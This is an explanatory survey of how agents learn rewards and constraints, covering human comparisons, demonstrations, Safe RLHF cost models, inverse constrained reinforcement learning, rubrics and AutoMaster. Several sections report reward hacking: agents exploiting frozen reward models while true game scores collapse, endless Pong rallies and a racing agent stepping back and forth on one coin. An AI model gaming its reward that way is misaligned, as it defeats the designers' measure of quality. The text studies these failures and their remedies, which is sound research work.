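People also sometimes press the wrong button. Under the plain formula, a wrong answer about two very different clips produces a huge loss and can distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. Every choice then has a probability of at least 5%, so the loss on any answer is at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.

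Because the formula depends only on differences, adding the same amount to every step of two equally long clips does not change the prediction. Christiano and colleagues fix the scale by shifting the predicted rewards to average zero and keeping their spread constant. They also removed early endings from their tasks, because ending an episode when a robot falls would have taught it to stay upright without help from the judges.

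### Backflips and Atari games

For the main experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. Each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of this work. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
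| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Lands upright and repeats |
| Running forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stays level for much of the time |

The last three tasks had no existing reward function. The researchers themselves gave the feedback on these tasks and judged the results from videos, so the results are demonstrations of what is possible more than measurements. The robot and Atari tasks have true scores, which the agent never received, but each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

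On some tasks, comparisons worked better than the original reward function. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns any reward. The contractors preferred clips in which it came closer to overtaking, which gave it something to learn from. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was due to errors, inconsistency between contractors and uneven working hours.

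They also tested parts of the method separately. Asking people for comparisons instead of scores made their answers more consistent and produced much better agents in the robot tasks. In Atari, neither comparisons nor scores were reliably better. Showing clips instead of single frames also helped a lot. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, and people needed a moment to understand any clip, however short. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clip length at which this initial moment no longer took up most of the time spent on a comparison.

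In the most important test, all the comparisons were collected at the beginning of training, so the reward model later had to score behaviour unlike anything in its data. In Pong, it sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good, so the agent played endless rallies.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent that starts from random behaviour may never produce a clip worth preferring. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by starting with a few recorded games from an expert tester. The agent first learned to imitate these demonstrations and then improved through comparisons. In some experiments, the program also created comparisons automatically by pairing clips from the demonstrations with early clips of the agent and marking the demonstrations as better.

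"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" tested agents on nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons each. In most experiments a program made the comparisons using the game score, which allowed many more runs. Demonstrations typically halved the number of comparisons needed for a given performance. They mattered most in games that require long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro, the agents became better than humans.

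Poor demonstrations hurt the agents' performance. The expert played Enduro badly, and agents did worse with the recordings than without them. In Breakout, the human player never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, so automatic comparisons that favoured the recordings limited how well the agent played.

Real contractors did clearly worse than the program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They had tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward the first part of such a move, and the agent repeated it without making progress. Ibarz and colleagues call these traps "reward pits". In the game example, a tester who prefers every clip in which the character faces the goal may end up with a character that just stands facing it.

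### Over-optimisation

Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

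When comparisons continued during training, people or the program could mark such behaviour as worse soon after it appeared. Scores still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when answers contained errors, but lasting reward hacking occurred only with frozen reward models.

Over-optimisation is a form of reward hacking in which the predicted reward rises while true quality falls. It depends on how hard the agent optimises. Training on an imperfect reward model improves true quality at first, but more training eventually reduces it.

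In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models, which companies train with a similar loop called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The comparisons are between written responses to a prompt instead of clips. Because human judgements of quality would have been too expensive, a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

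They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the trained policy's choices become less like those of the policy it started from. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model; α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly errors offset it.

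To illustrate best-of-n, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Responses to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 responses is no better here than choosing from 6, although the reward model's own score for the chosen response keeps rising.

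Random noise in the reward model's scores can explain part of the shortfall. If a score is the true quality plus noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half the advantage of a high-scoring response comes from quality and half from noise. Such noise slows improvement but can't make true quality fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that other errors are also involved. The Pong and Atari results suggest that some of these errors may arise because optimisation leads the agent into behaviour that the reward model never learned to score.

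Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 for their simulated robots, so the minimum depends heavily on the task. Repeating the same comparisons four times during training brought no benefit, while four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

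Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these algorithms also over-optimise, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* relies on another language model, GPT-4, to judge the true quality of the responses, which weakens its evidence. A correction meant to stop the models from winning with longer responses did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

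### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the compared responses. As the number of random draws from a bell curve grows, the best draw tends to be further above the average, but the gap grows very slowly.

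With p at 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling on gain by 37%, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising K by only about 0.7. For best-of-n, this means choosing from about twice as many responses.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gain grew roughly as predicted, even when random errors changed a third of the answers. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The researchers identified the best amount of optimisation from the gold score, which a designer with real human judges can't do. The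 tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing responses, and the researchers leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### Remedies

Collecting new comparisons during training has the most direct support, from both the Pong and the Atari experiments. It keeps the reward model up to date with the agent's behaviour, but it requires people to stay available.

Limiting the KL divergence takes less work. A common way to do it is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early avoids the decline in gold score if the designer knows when to stop.

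Another approach is to train several reward models and rely less on their scores where they differ. A pessimistic method might use the lowest score, so that the agent gains nothing from behaviour that only one model scores highly. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles or pessimism reduced over-optimisation, but they did not test these methods themselves. The title of one cited paper, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking. Models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake, and comparing their scores won't reveal it.

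### What each kind of judgement reveals

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. At four seconds per choice, a person could supply at most 900 bits an hour, but Ibarz and colleagues put the actual figure at a few hundred. A demonstration conveys far more because it contains an action for every step, though comparisons can provide information that demonstrations leave out.

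In the earlier example of inverse reinforcement learning, each step carried a penalty of 1 and each step in lava carried an extra penalty of c, so the shortcut through lava had a total penalty of 8 + 3c. The recordings showed only that c was greater than 4/3. Now suppose a tester compares the shortcut with clumsy routes that no skilled player would record. The tester prefers a dry route of 40 steps to the shortcut, so 8 + 3c is greater than 40. The tester also prefers the shortcut to a dry route of 100 steps, so 8 + 3c is less than 100. These two answers place c between about 10.7 and 30.7.

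Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They express feedback as inequalities between the total rewards of two paths, each of which rules out some reward functions. A demonstration means that the expert's path is at least as good as every other path from the same start. A correction means that the improved path is at least as good as the original, and an emergency stop means that staying put is at least as good as carrying on. Since all of these are comparisons between paths, a complete set of comparisons contains every inequality the other types can supply, along with others, such as the order of two bad paths. It therefore leaves the smallest set of possible reward functions.

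The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner already knows.
- The teacher never makes a mistake.
- The teacher can compare any two paths, even from different starting points, and can answer an unlimited number of questions.
- At least one comparison adds something that the other type of feedback doesn't already imply.

The third assumption matters most in practice. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five pieces of feedback in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because each demonstration implies many inequalities and each comparison only one. Comparisons became about as informative after 15 to 20 questions. The result therefore favours comparisons when they are plentiful and demonstrations when feedback is scarce.

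More feedback of any type may not be enough if it all comes from one environment. For example, no demonstration or comparison on a map without lava can show how bad lava is. Larian and colleagues prove that such gaps can remain even with unlimited feedback from one environment, and that feedback from a suitable second environment can close them.

### Six types of feedback in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested how well agents learn from six types of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, ratings from 1 to 10, descriptions (which give a value to a group of similar situations), and comparisons between two such groups. The experiments used ten simulated tasks in walking, driving and moving objects, with 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type.

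Other types of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many tasks. The two descriptive types generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Descriptions were also less affected by errors than ratings and comparisons were.

Programs generated all the feedback, so these results don't show that designers should replace comparisons with descriptions. Each description gave the average true reward of a group of states, which a person would find very hard to estimate. Equal numbers of items also require very different amounts of effort, since 10,000 expert demonstrations would take far longer to produce than 10,000 choices.

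In the experiments, a reward model's agreement with the true reward, which is a common check on reward models, was also a poor predictor of how well an agent trained on it would perform. In one task, a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with reward models that agreed poorly with the true reward. In another, a four-legged robot performed badly despite good agreement. To judge a reward model, a designer therefore has to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves, as with a hand-written reward function.

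Averaging the reward models from all six types worked as well as the best single type in one running task, but no better than a typical type in a walking task.

### Choosing what to ask

How much a comparison teaches depends on which clips the person sees. Larian and colleagues tested this on grid maps with lava. When the program chose questions at random, emergency stops taught the learner more than comparisons. People stop an agent just before it enters lava, so every stop teaches the learner about the main danger, whereas two random paths rarely differ in how much lava they touch. When an algorithm chose the maps and questions carefully, every type of feedback led to almost perfect behaviour on new maps. But that algorithm had the true reward function, which a designer who needs comparisons lacks.

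A program without access to the true reward can look for the questions whose answers would be most informative. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes a method that picks the pair of clips with the highest expected information gain. The possible reward functions predict different answers for such a pair, and the person can easily choose between the clips. Two nearly identical clips are hard to compare, so the person's answer would be close to random. He reports that the method needed about a tenth as much data as earlier methods, though this figure comes from his own group's work.

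Results with neural networks are less encouraging. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, and in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement from the same approach and went back to random pairs. Disagreement between a few networks may be too crude a measure of what the reward model still has to learn.

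Letting people give richer answers also gets more information from each question. Bıyık describes interfaces in which people can say that two options are about the same, how strongly they prefer one, or which attribute they want more of, such as speed. People can also comment on a single clip in ordinary language. This took about half as long as comparisons to achieve the same amount of learning, partly because people had only one clip to watch.

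Clip length also limits which questions a tester can answer. In a clip of 25 steps, a single step in lava is 4% of the clip, so a tester can see whether the character touches lava but not whether it keeps to a 1% limit. Longer clips would show the rate but take longer to watch. Even then, the Bradley-Terry model described here would learn a fixed penalty for lava, because it adds up a reward for each step, and a fixed penalty can't reliably hold an event at a chosen rate.

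## Methods that combine constraints with human or AI judgement

Constrained reinforcement learning can hold behaviour to a chosen rate, but somebody has to write a test for that behaviour. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't require a written test, but it can't control the rate. Some methods combine the two by learning the test from people and enforcing it with a Lagrange multiplier. Others start with written rules and learn from people how much each rule matters, or use an AI model in place of the expert.

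### Inferring forbidden states from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from the places that experts avoid even though going through them would earn more reward. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this differs from inverse reinforcement learning because the designer has already written the reward function and only the constraints are missing.

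*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) argues that specifying the reward and learning the constraints from an expert suits many tasks, because the main goal is usually easy to write down but the list of things not to do is hard. In the paper's example, the shortest way to a goal in a simulator crosses a bridge. In the real world a lion occupies the bridge, so the expert takes a longer route. An agent trained only on the reward would take the bridge and encounter the lion. An agent that also has the expert's recordings can work out that the bridge is off limits without knowing why.

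Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that an expert takes a path ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the total reward on the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted paths. Forbidding a state removes every path through it, which makes Z smaller and the remaining paths more probable. The best constraint to add is the one that removes the most probability without removing any path that an expert took.

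Suppose the game character loses 1 point per step and can reach the goal by three routes. The player records five runs and takes the dry route each time.

| Route | Steps | Probability with no ban | With lava banned | With mud banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through lava | 8 | 98.0% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Dry route | 12 | 1.8% | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| Route through mud | 14 | 0.2% | 11.9% | 0% |

The player avoided both lava and mud, but only avoiding the lava reduced its reward. Banning lava raises the probability of each recorded run from 1.8% to 88.1%, while banning mud barely changes it, so the algorithm bans lava first.

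It then considers the mud again. A second ban would raise the probability to 100%, but the evidence for it is weak, because a player with no objection to mud would have a 53% chance of never taking the muddy route in five runs. Over fifty runs, that chance would be about 0.2%.

The algorithm needs a stopping rule, because the constraints that fit best forbid everything the expert didn't do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the formula that subtracts a penalty for the size of the constraint set. Scobee and Sastry instead stop when a new constraint improves the fit by less than a cutoff. They measure fit by the KL divergence between the recorded and predicted paths, which doesn't depend on the number of recordings. In the example, banning mud lowers the divergence by 0.127, which is above the cutoff of 0.1 used in their main experiments,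 so the algorithm would ban mud after only five runs. In their grid experiments, a lower cutoff produced more false constraints, while using more demonstrations produced fewer.

The researchers also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward function from people crossing the empty space, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked for forbidden ones. The algorithm found the obstacle, though it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three clear squares as forbidden.

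Inverse reinforcement learning couldn't determine from the player's recordings how bad lava is for the game character. A ban settles this, because the agent would take even a long detour to avoid lava. However, Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a ban only if every demonstration respects it. If the player touches lava once in fifty runs, a ban would make that run impossible, so the algorithm rejects the ban. The method therefore can't recover the designer's real requirement, which is that at most 1% of steps are in lava.

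Anwar and colleagues also infer only bans, but they replace the list of forbidden states with a neural network, so the method works when there are too many states to check one by one. The network scores each state and action from 0 to 1, with values near 1 meaning permitted. Training alternates between the policy and the network. A Lagrangian method trains the policy to earn reward within the current constraints, and the network is then updated to score the expert's behaviour higher and the agent's lower. A regularisation term discourages low scores, which keeps the constraints few. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the constraint in a related method as a classifier that distinguishes the learner's states from the expert's.

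All the experts in Anwar and colleagues' tests were simulated agents. In one test, an agent was supposed to drive round a track, earning 3 points whenever it entered a tile with a coin. Without constraints, it stepped back and forth on one coin, but with the learned constraints it did as well as the expert. Two simulated walking robots also learned to respect a limit on moving backwards. A variant of GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, did as well as the learned constraints in these tests.

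The researchers took the constraints each method had learned from a four-legged robot and applied them to a much simpler robot and to another with two disabled legs. Only Anwar and colleagues' constraints let the new robots reach expert performance. The GAIL variant's constraints kept the new robots from breaking the rule but forbade so much else that they earned less reward than robots trained without constraints.

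People differ in what they want as well as in what they avoid. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming a single type of expert and a fully known reward function. Its method groups demonstrations by the preferences behind them and learns separate reward weights for each group, but one set of constraints for all. In the game, one player might hurry and another explore, but both would stay off the lava.

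In all of these methods, people record their demonstrations before training and are not needed during it. The designer still has to decide which kinds of constraint the algorithm may consider.

### A separate cost learned from comparisons

Designers of language models often want to limit harmful behaviour, which is hard to test for and which nobody wants to demonstrate. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, learns the limit from human judgements. People choose the more helpful of two answers, and these choices train a reward model. They also say which answer is safer and whether each is safe, and these judgements train a separate cost model.

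*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the cost model's loss for a pair of answers as

loss = −log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂)

Here c₁ is the cost of the less safe answer and c₂ the cost of the safer one. Each s is 1 if people called that answer unsafe and −1 if they called it safe, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The safe and unsafe labels make it possible to set a limit on cost. The comparison loss depends only on the difference between two answers' costs, so a cost model trained on comparisons alone would have no meaningful zero. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer about mixing cleaning products a cost of 0.5 and a safe one a cost of −1. The loss is 0.20 for the comparison and 0.79 for the two labels. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the comparison loss the same but raises the label loss to 1.39, because the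 safe answer now has a positive cost. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

The language model then learns to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit that the designer sets in advance, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes. Each answer receives its reward and cost at its last word. Training divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, so that a larger λ doesn't make the updates larger. With λ at 9, the cost has 90% of the weight and the reward 10%. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same design to models that also take images. It updates the logarithm of λ, so λ can never become negative.

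Some evidence suggests that safety needs its own model. In *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of human judgements, the helpfulness reward did not correlate significantly with whether people called an answer safe. The language model Alpaca-7B's answers to hostile prompts also had lower costs after Safe RLHF training. But those costs came from a cost model, so this result can't rule out over-optimisation.

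A limit on average cost is also weaker than a limit on the rate of unsafe answers. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the model meets a limit of zero, although one answer is extremely harmful. With a 1% limit on unsafe answers, the designer would at least know how many to expect.

Several later methods change the limit or the way training enforces it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three of them:

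- HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence instead of only on average.
- RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.
- SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. One reason to seek alternatives to Safe RLHF is the computation it requires. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF has to train three models, one for reward, one for cost and one to generate the answers.

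### Limits on a reward model's own score

A constraint can also protect training from a flawed reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues introduced constrained RLHF in 2023. As Girgis and colleagues and others describe it, the method sets a threshold for each part of a combined reward and adjusts the weights with Lagrange multipliers, to keep training from raising a score once a higher score no longer means better behaviour.

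The designer needs to know where the score stops being reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reproduces the method with a single reward model. The researchers train several policies to maximise the score, and a "gold" model rates their true quality in place of human judges. They find the score at which quality starts to fall in each run and use the lowest of these scores as the limit. The final policy has to reach that limit while staying close to its starting point, so it gains nothing from a higher score.

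In this method, people make the comparisons that train the reward model, then judge the quality of several over-trained policies to find the turning point. A gold model can replace the human judges in an experiment, but a designer who had a reliable gold model could train on it directly. Human judges have to rate policies again whenever the reward model changes.

### Rules that people revise by choosing

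People who write their own rules can misjudge the drawbacks of those rules. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* reports a study of this with 31 participants and a simulated transport robot in a factory. The participants drew traffic rules on a map, such as one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Each participant drew between 10 and 38 rules, with an average of 21.

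The program first planned routes that obeyed all the rules. It then showed each participant up to 20 pairs of routes, with the duration of each route and the rules it broke. A simple model of the choices gives each rule a penalty in seconds and assumes that the person prefers the route with the lower total of travel time and penalties for broken rules.

Suppose one route takes 60 seconds and obeys every rule, while another takes 45 seconds but crosses an area to avoid. A participant who picks the faster route values the rule at no more than 15 seconds. If the same participant later refuses a similar crossing that saves 5 seconds, they value the rule at no less than 5 seconds. When the answers allow a range of values, the program keeps the strictest ones.

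All but one of the participants accepted at least one route that departed from their original specification. The robot's tasks took 81% longer on average with the original rules than with no rules, and 55% longer after the comparisons. Results also became more alike across participants, and improved most for those whose rules had slowed the robot most.

These figures show that people will relax their rules when they see how much the rules lengthen the robot's routes, but they don't clearly show that the resulting specification is better. The program started with every rule at full strength and could only weaken rules, so shorter routes were likely. The participants' ratings of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout. The robot also became less predictable, which matters to people who share a floor with it. Almost half of the participants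 wanted to edit the rules themselves during the comparisons. Most participants came from one university's engineering faculty, so they may not represent factory staff.

The study used a route planner, which can work out an alternative immediately. A game designer could ask the same kind of question about thresholds, for example by comparing a character that spends 1% of its time in lava with one that spends 3% and arrives sooner. But the designer would have to train a policy for each alternative. And if the program used the answers as it did for the robot, it would produce fixed penalties instead of limits.

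### A written reward as evidence of intent

Inverse reward design needs no further input from the person who wrote the specification. As Girgis and colleagues describe it, the method treats the written reward function as a single observation of what the designer wanted and estimates how likely different candidates for the true reward function are.

How much we can infer from a reward function depends on the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer writes a reward function that doesn't mention lava, and was equally likely beforehand to care about lava or not. If the training map contains no lava, both kinds of designer would write the same function, so the chance that lava matters stays at 50%. If the map is full of lava, a designer who cares would probably mention it, forgetting only, say, 5% of the time. The chance that lava matters then falls to 0.05/(1 + 0.05), or about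 5%.

An agent trained on the first map could therefore treat lava on a new map as possibly forbidden and go round it, whereas an agent trained in the ordinary way would act as if the lava carried no penalty. Girgis and colleagues consider the approach particularly useful when environments change. Their own work deals with environments that stay the same, where they think it is more appropriate to state the required behaviour explicitly.

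The method helps with omissions, but it needs a model of how designers write reward functions. The 5% in the example was chosen without evidence, and a designer who forgets more often would leave much more doubt.

### A model in the expert's place

Language models can now do many of the jobs that experts do in the methods above. Methods that use them differ in what people still write and what they leave to the model.

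| Method | What people write | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Principles | Which of two answers fits them better |
| Rubrics | Criteria and points | Whether an answer meets each criterion |
| Model-written reward code | A description of the task | Which events earn reward, and how much |
| Machine-selected demonstrations | Tasks and tests of success | Which ways of working to copy |

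In AI feedback, a model compares answers using written principles, and a reward model is trained on its choices as it would be on human choices. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, whose principles concern helpfulness and harmlessness. Girgis and colleagues point out that training in practice combines these aims into a single score. A principle such as "avoid harmful advice" is then one influence on that score and has no threshold of its own.

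A rubric keeps the criteria separate until a model has checked the answer against each one and the program adds up the points. Since each check works like an indicator function, the problem of choosing weights returns. Girgis and colleagues describe a system that scores answers for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, with equal weight for each. If each is worth one point, a dangerous answer that is otherwise perfect gets 3, while a polite and safe refusal with no useful content gets 2. One remedy they mention is to count some criteria only if an answer meets a minimum on others. If the other three counted only when an answer was safe, the dangerous answer would get 0.

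Another remedy is to give each criterion a limit and let multipliers set the weights. Girgis and colleagues' own method does this with indicator functions. They found a problem with combining multipliers and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO generates a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. If the program adds up the reward and costs before dividing, changing one multiplier also changes the spread, which changes the effective weights of the reward and the other costs.

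Rare events also have little influence on such a sum. An event that occurs in 1% of answers has a spread of about 0.1, so if the reward has a spread of 1 and the same weight, the event has a tenth of the reward's influence. Girgis and colleagues therefore divide the reward and each cost by its own spread before applying the multipliers. They compared the two versions on a ten-by-ten grid where lava covered 20% of the tiles, with limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on running low on battery. Their version learned more steadily over 512,000 episodes.

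Methods such as Eureka and RDA also spare the engineer from setting the weights, but they do so by having a model write the reward code. People still describe the task, and the trained policies must still be evaluated by a success test, a person or another model.

### Demonstrations chosen by an AI agent

The most detailed recent results concern demonstrations. In *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent decided what a smaller language model should imitate. The smaller model was trained with supervised fine-tuning (behavioural cloning applied to text) rather than reinforcement learning.

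The teacher, a large model called DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three fields. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra read the attempts to find habits to discourage and useful behaviour that the teacher rarely showed. It wrote and tested instructions, called skills, to change how the teacher worked, then selected 512 attempts for the student to copy. After each round, the agent saw the student's benchmark results and could revise its choices, for up to five rounds.

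The aim was to find a better test of a good demonstration than whether it succeeded. In one task, the teacher had to repair a program that sometimes froze. Its attempts with and without the skills would both pass a filter for success, because each produced a program that handled 100 records with four workers. With the skills, the teacher also checked that the repair held for one, two and eight workers.

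For comparison, the team trained students on 512 randomly chosen successful attempts by the same teacher working without skills. The students had 4 or 9 billion parameters. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Student | Random successes | AutoMaster | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 4B | 22.5 | 28.1 | 5.6 (1.1 to 10.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9B | 26.6 | 35.6 | 9.0 (2.3 to 16.1) |
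| BrowseComp (web searches) | 4B | 43.2 | 46.1 | 2.9 (−1.1 to 6.9) |
| BrowseComp | 9B | 46.9 | 51.5 | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.8) |
| Doc2Repo (software engineering) | 4B | 32.3 | 33.7 | 1.4 (−1.9 to 5.3) |
| Doc2Repo | 9B | 36.1 | 40.8 | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.9) |

The scores rose in all six settings, but two of the intervals include zero. The comparison is also biased in AutoMaster's favour, because the agent saw scores on the same benchmarks after every round and used them to choose the final student, while the baseline had only one student per setting. Choosing the best of several noisy results exaggerates how good it is. The best round beat the first by 2.2 to 4.9 points, and the smaller student beat the baseline in every round on only one of the three benchmarks. The intervals reflect variation between benchmark tasks, not between training runs.

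Chen and colleagues also tested versions in which the agent could only write skills or only select attempts. These are a fairer comparison because the agent could still experiment and learn from the results. The full system beat the better of the two by 0.4 to 7.9 points. With the smaller student on Terminal-Bench, both partial versions did worse than training on random successes, so an agent's choice of demonstrations isn't always better than a random one.

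The students scored 2.2 to 4.0 points higher when their training examples included the skills that had guided the teacher, even though no student received those skills in the final tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that these written rules help the student learn when an action applies. A human expert's recordings usually lack such explanations, so an imitator has to guess why the expert did something.

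### Human judgement inherited through a model

AutoMaster counts as expert-free because people supplied only tasks, tests and benchmarks, and models did the rest. But those models were trained on human writing, so the method still relies on judgement that other people had written down for other purposes. For example, the agent's idea that a programmer should test a repair under several conditions had long been ordinary engineering practice.

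With AI feedback, the written principles are only part of the specification, and the rest is how the language model applies them. A designer can read a program that blocks moves into lava and see which moves it blocks, but nobody can read a language model to find out which answers it will label harmful. If a designer replaces the model with a newer one, the behaviour that training rewards may change even though the principles stay the same.

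A model's mistakes matter less when something else can catch them. In AutoMaster, programs checked whether attempts succeeded, so a poor choice of demonstrations would show up as a lower score. There is no such test for harm or natural movement, where a designer is most likely to want a judge. A designer who uses a model as the judge still needs people to judge a sample of the same behaviour, to find out how often the model agrees with them.

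## What each approach costs in people, computation and redesign

Written constraints take an engineer's time before training, demonstrations take a player's time, and comparisons take a tester's time while the agent learns. All three need computation, and with any of them the designer may have to go round the specification loop again. If each attempt counts as one round, the total cost is

total = setup + n × (people + computation)

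where n is the number of rounds and setup is the work that people do only once.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer costs $60 an hour, a player or tester $20, and a computer $1. The $20 is close to the $18.50 an hour that Rani, Booth and Sreedharan paid people recruited online in *Goals vs. Rewards* (2025) to specify tasks for simulated robots. The other prices, and the hours below, are illustrative.

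For the game character, the engineer spends two hours writing each of three tests (lava, marker and reaching the goal). A constrained training run takes 20 hours, about as long as it took to train Brodeur's vehicles. A player records fifty runs in three hours, and cloning them takes one hour of computation. A tester compares clips for five hours, the most that Christiano and colleagues needed for any of their main tasks. The engineer checks the agent for an hour after every round, and a redesign requires new recordings or new comparisons.

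| | Setup | People, each round | Computation, each round | Total for n rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | $360 | $60 | $20 | 360 + 80n |
| Demonstrations | $60 | $120 | $1 | 60 + 121n |
| Comparisons | $180 | $160 | $20 | 180 + 180n |

If the first attempt succeeds, demonstrations cost $181, comparisons $360 and constraints $440. Constraints become cheaper than comparisons in the second round ($520 against $540) and cheaper than demonstrations in the eighth ($1,000 against $1,028).

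A new map can also count as a round, because the player has to record new runs for it. The test for lava works on any map where the lava is labelled. Constraints would therefore have the advantage in a game with eight maps, even if every specification worked the first time.

The order of constraints and demonstrations depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | When constraints become cheaper than demonstrations |
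|---|---|
| None | Round 8 |
| The player costs as much as the engineer | Round 2 |
| The engineer needs 40 more hours to write a test for natural movement | Round 66 |
| Computation costs $4 an hour | Never |
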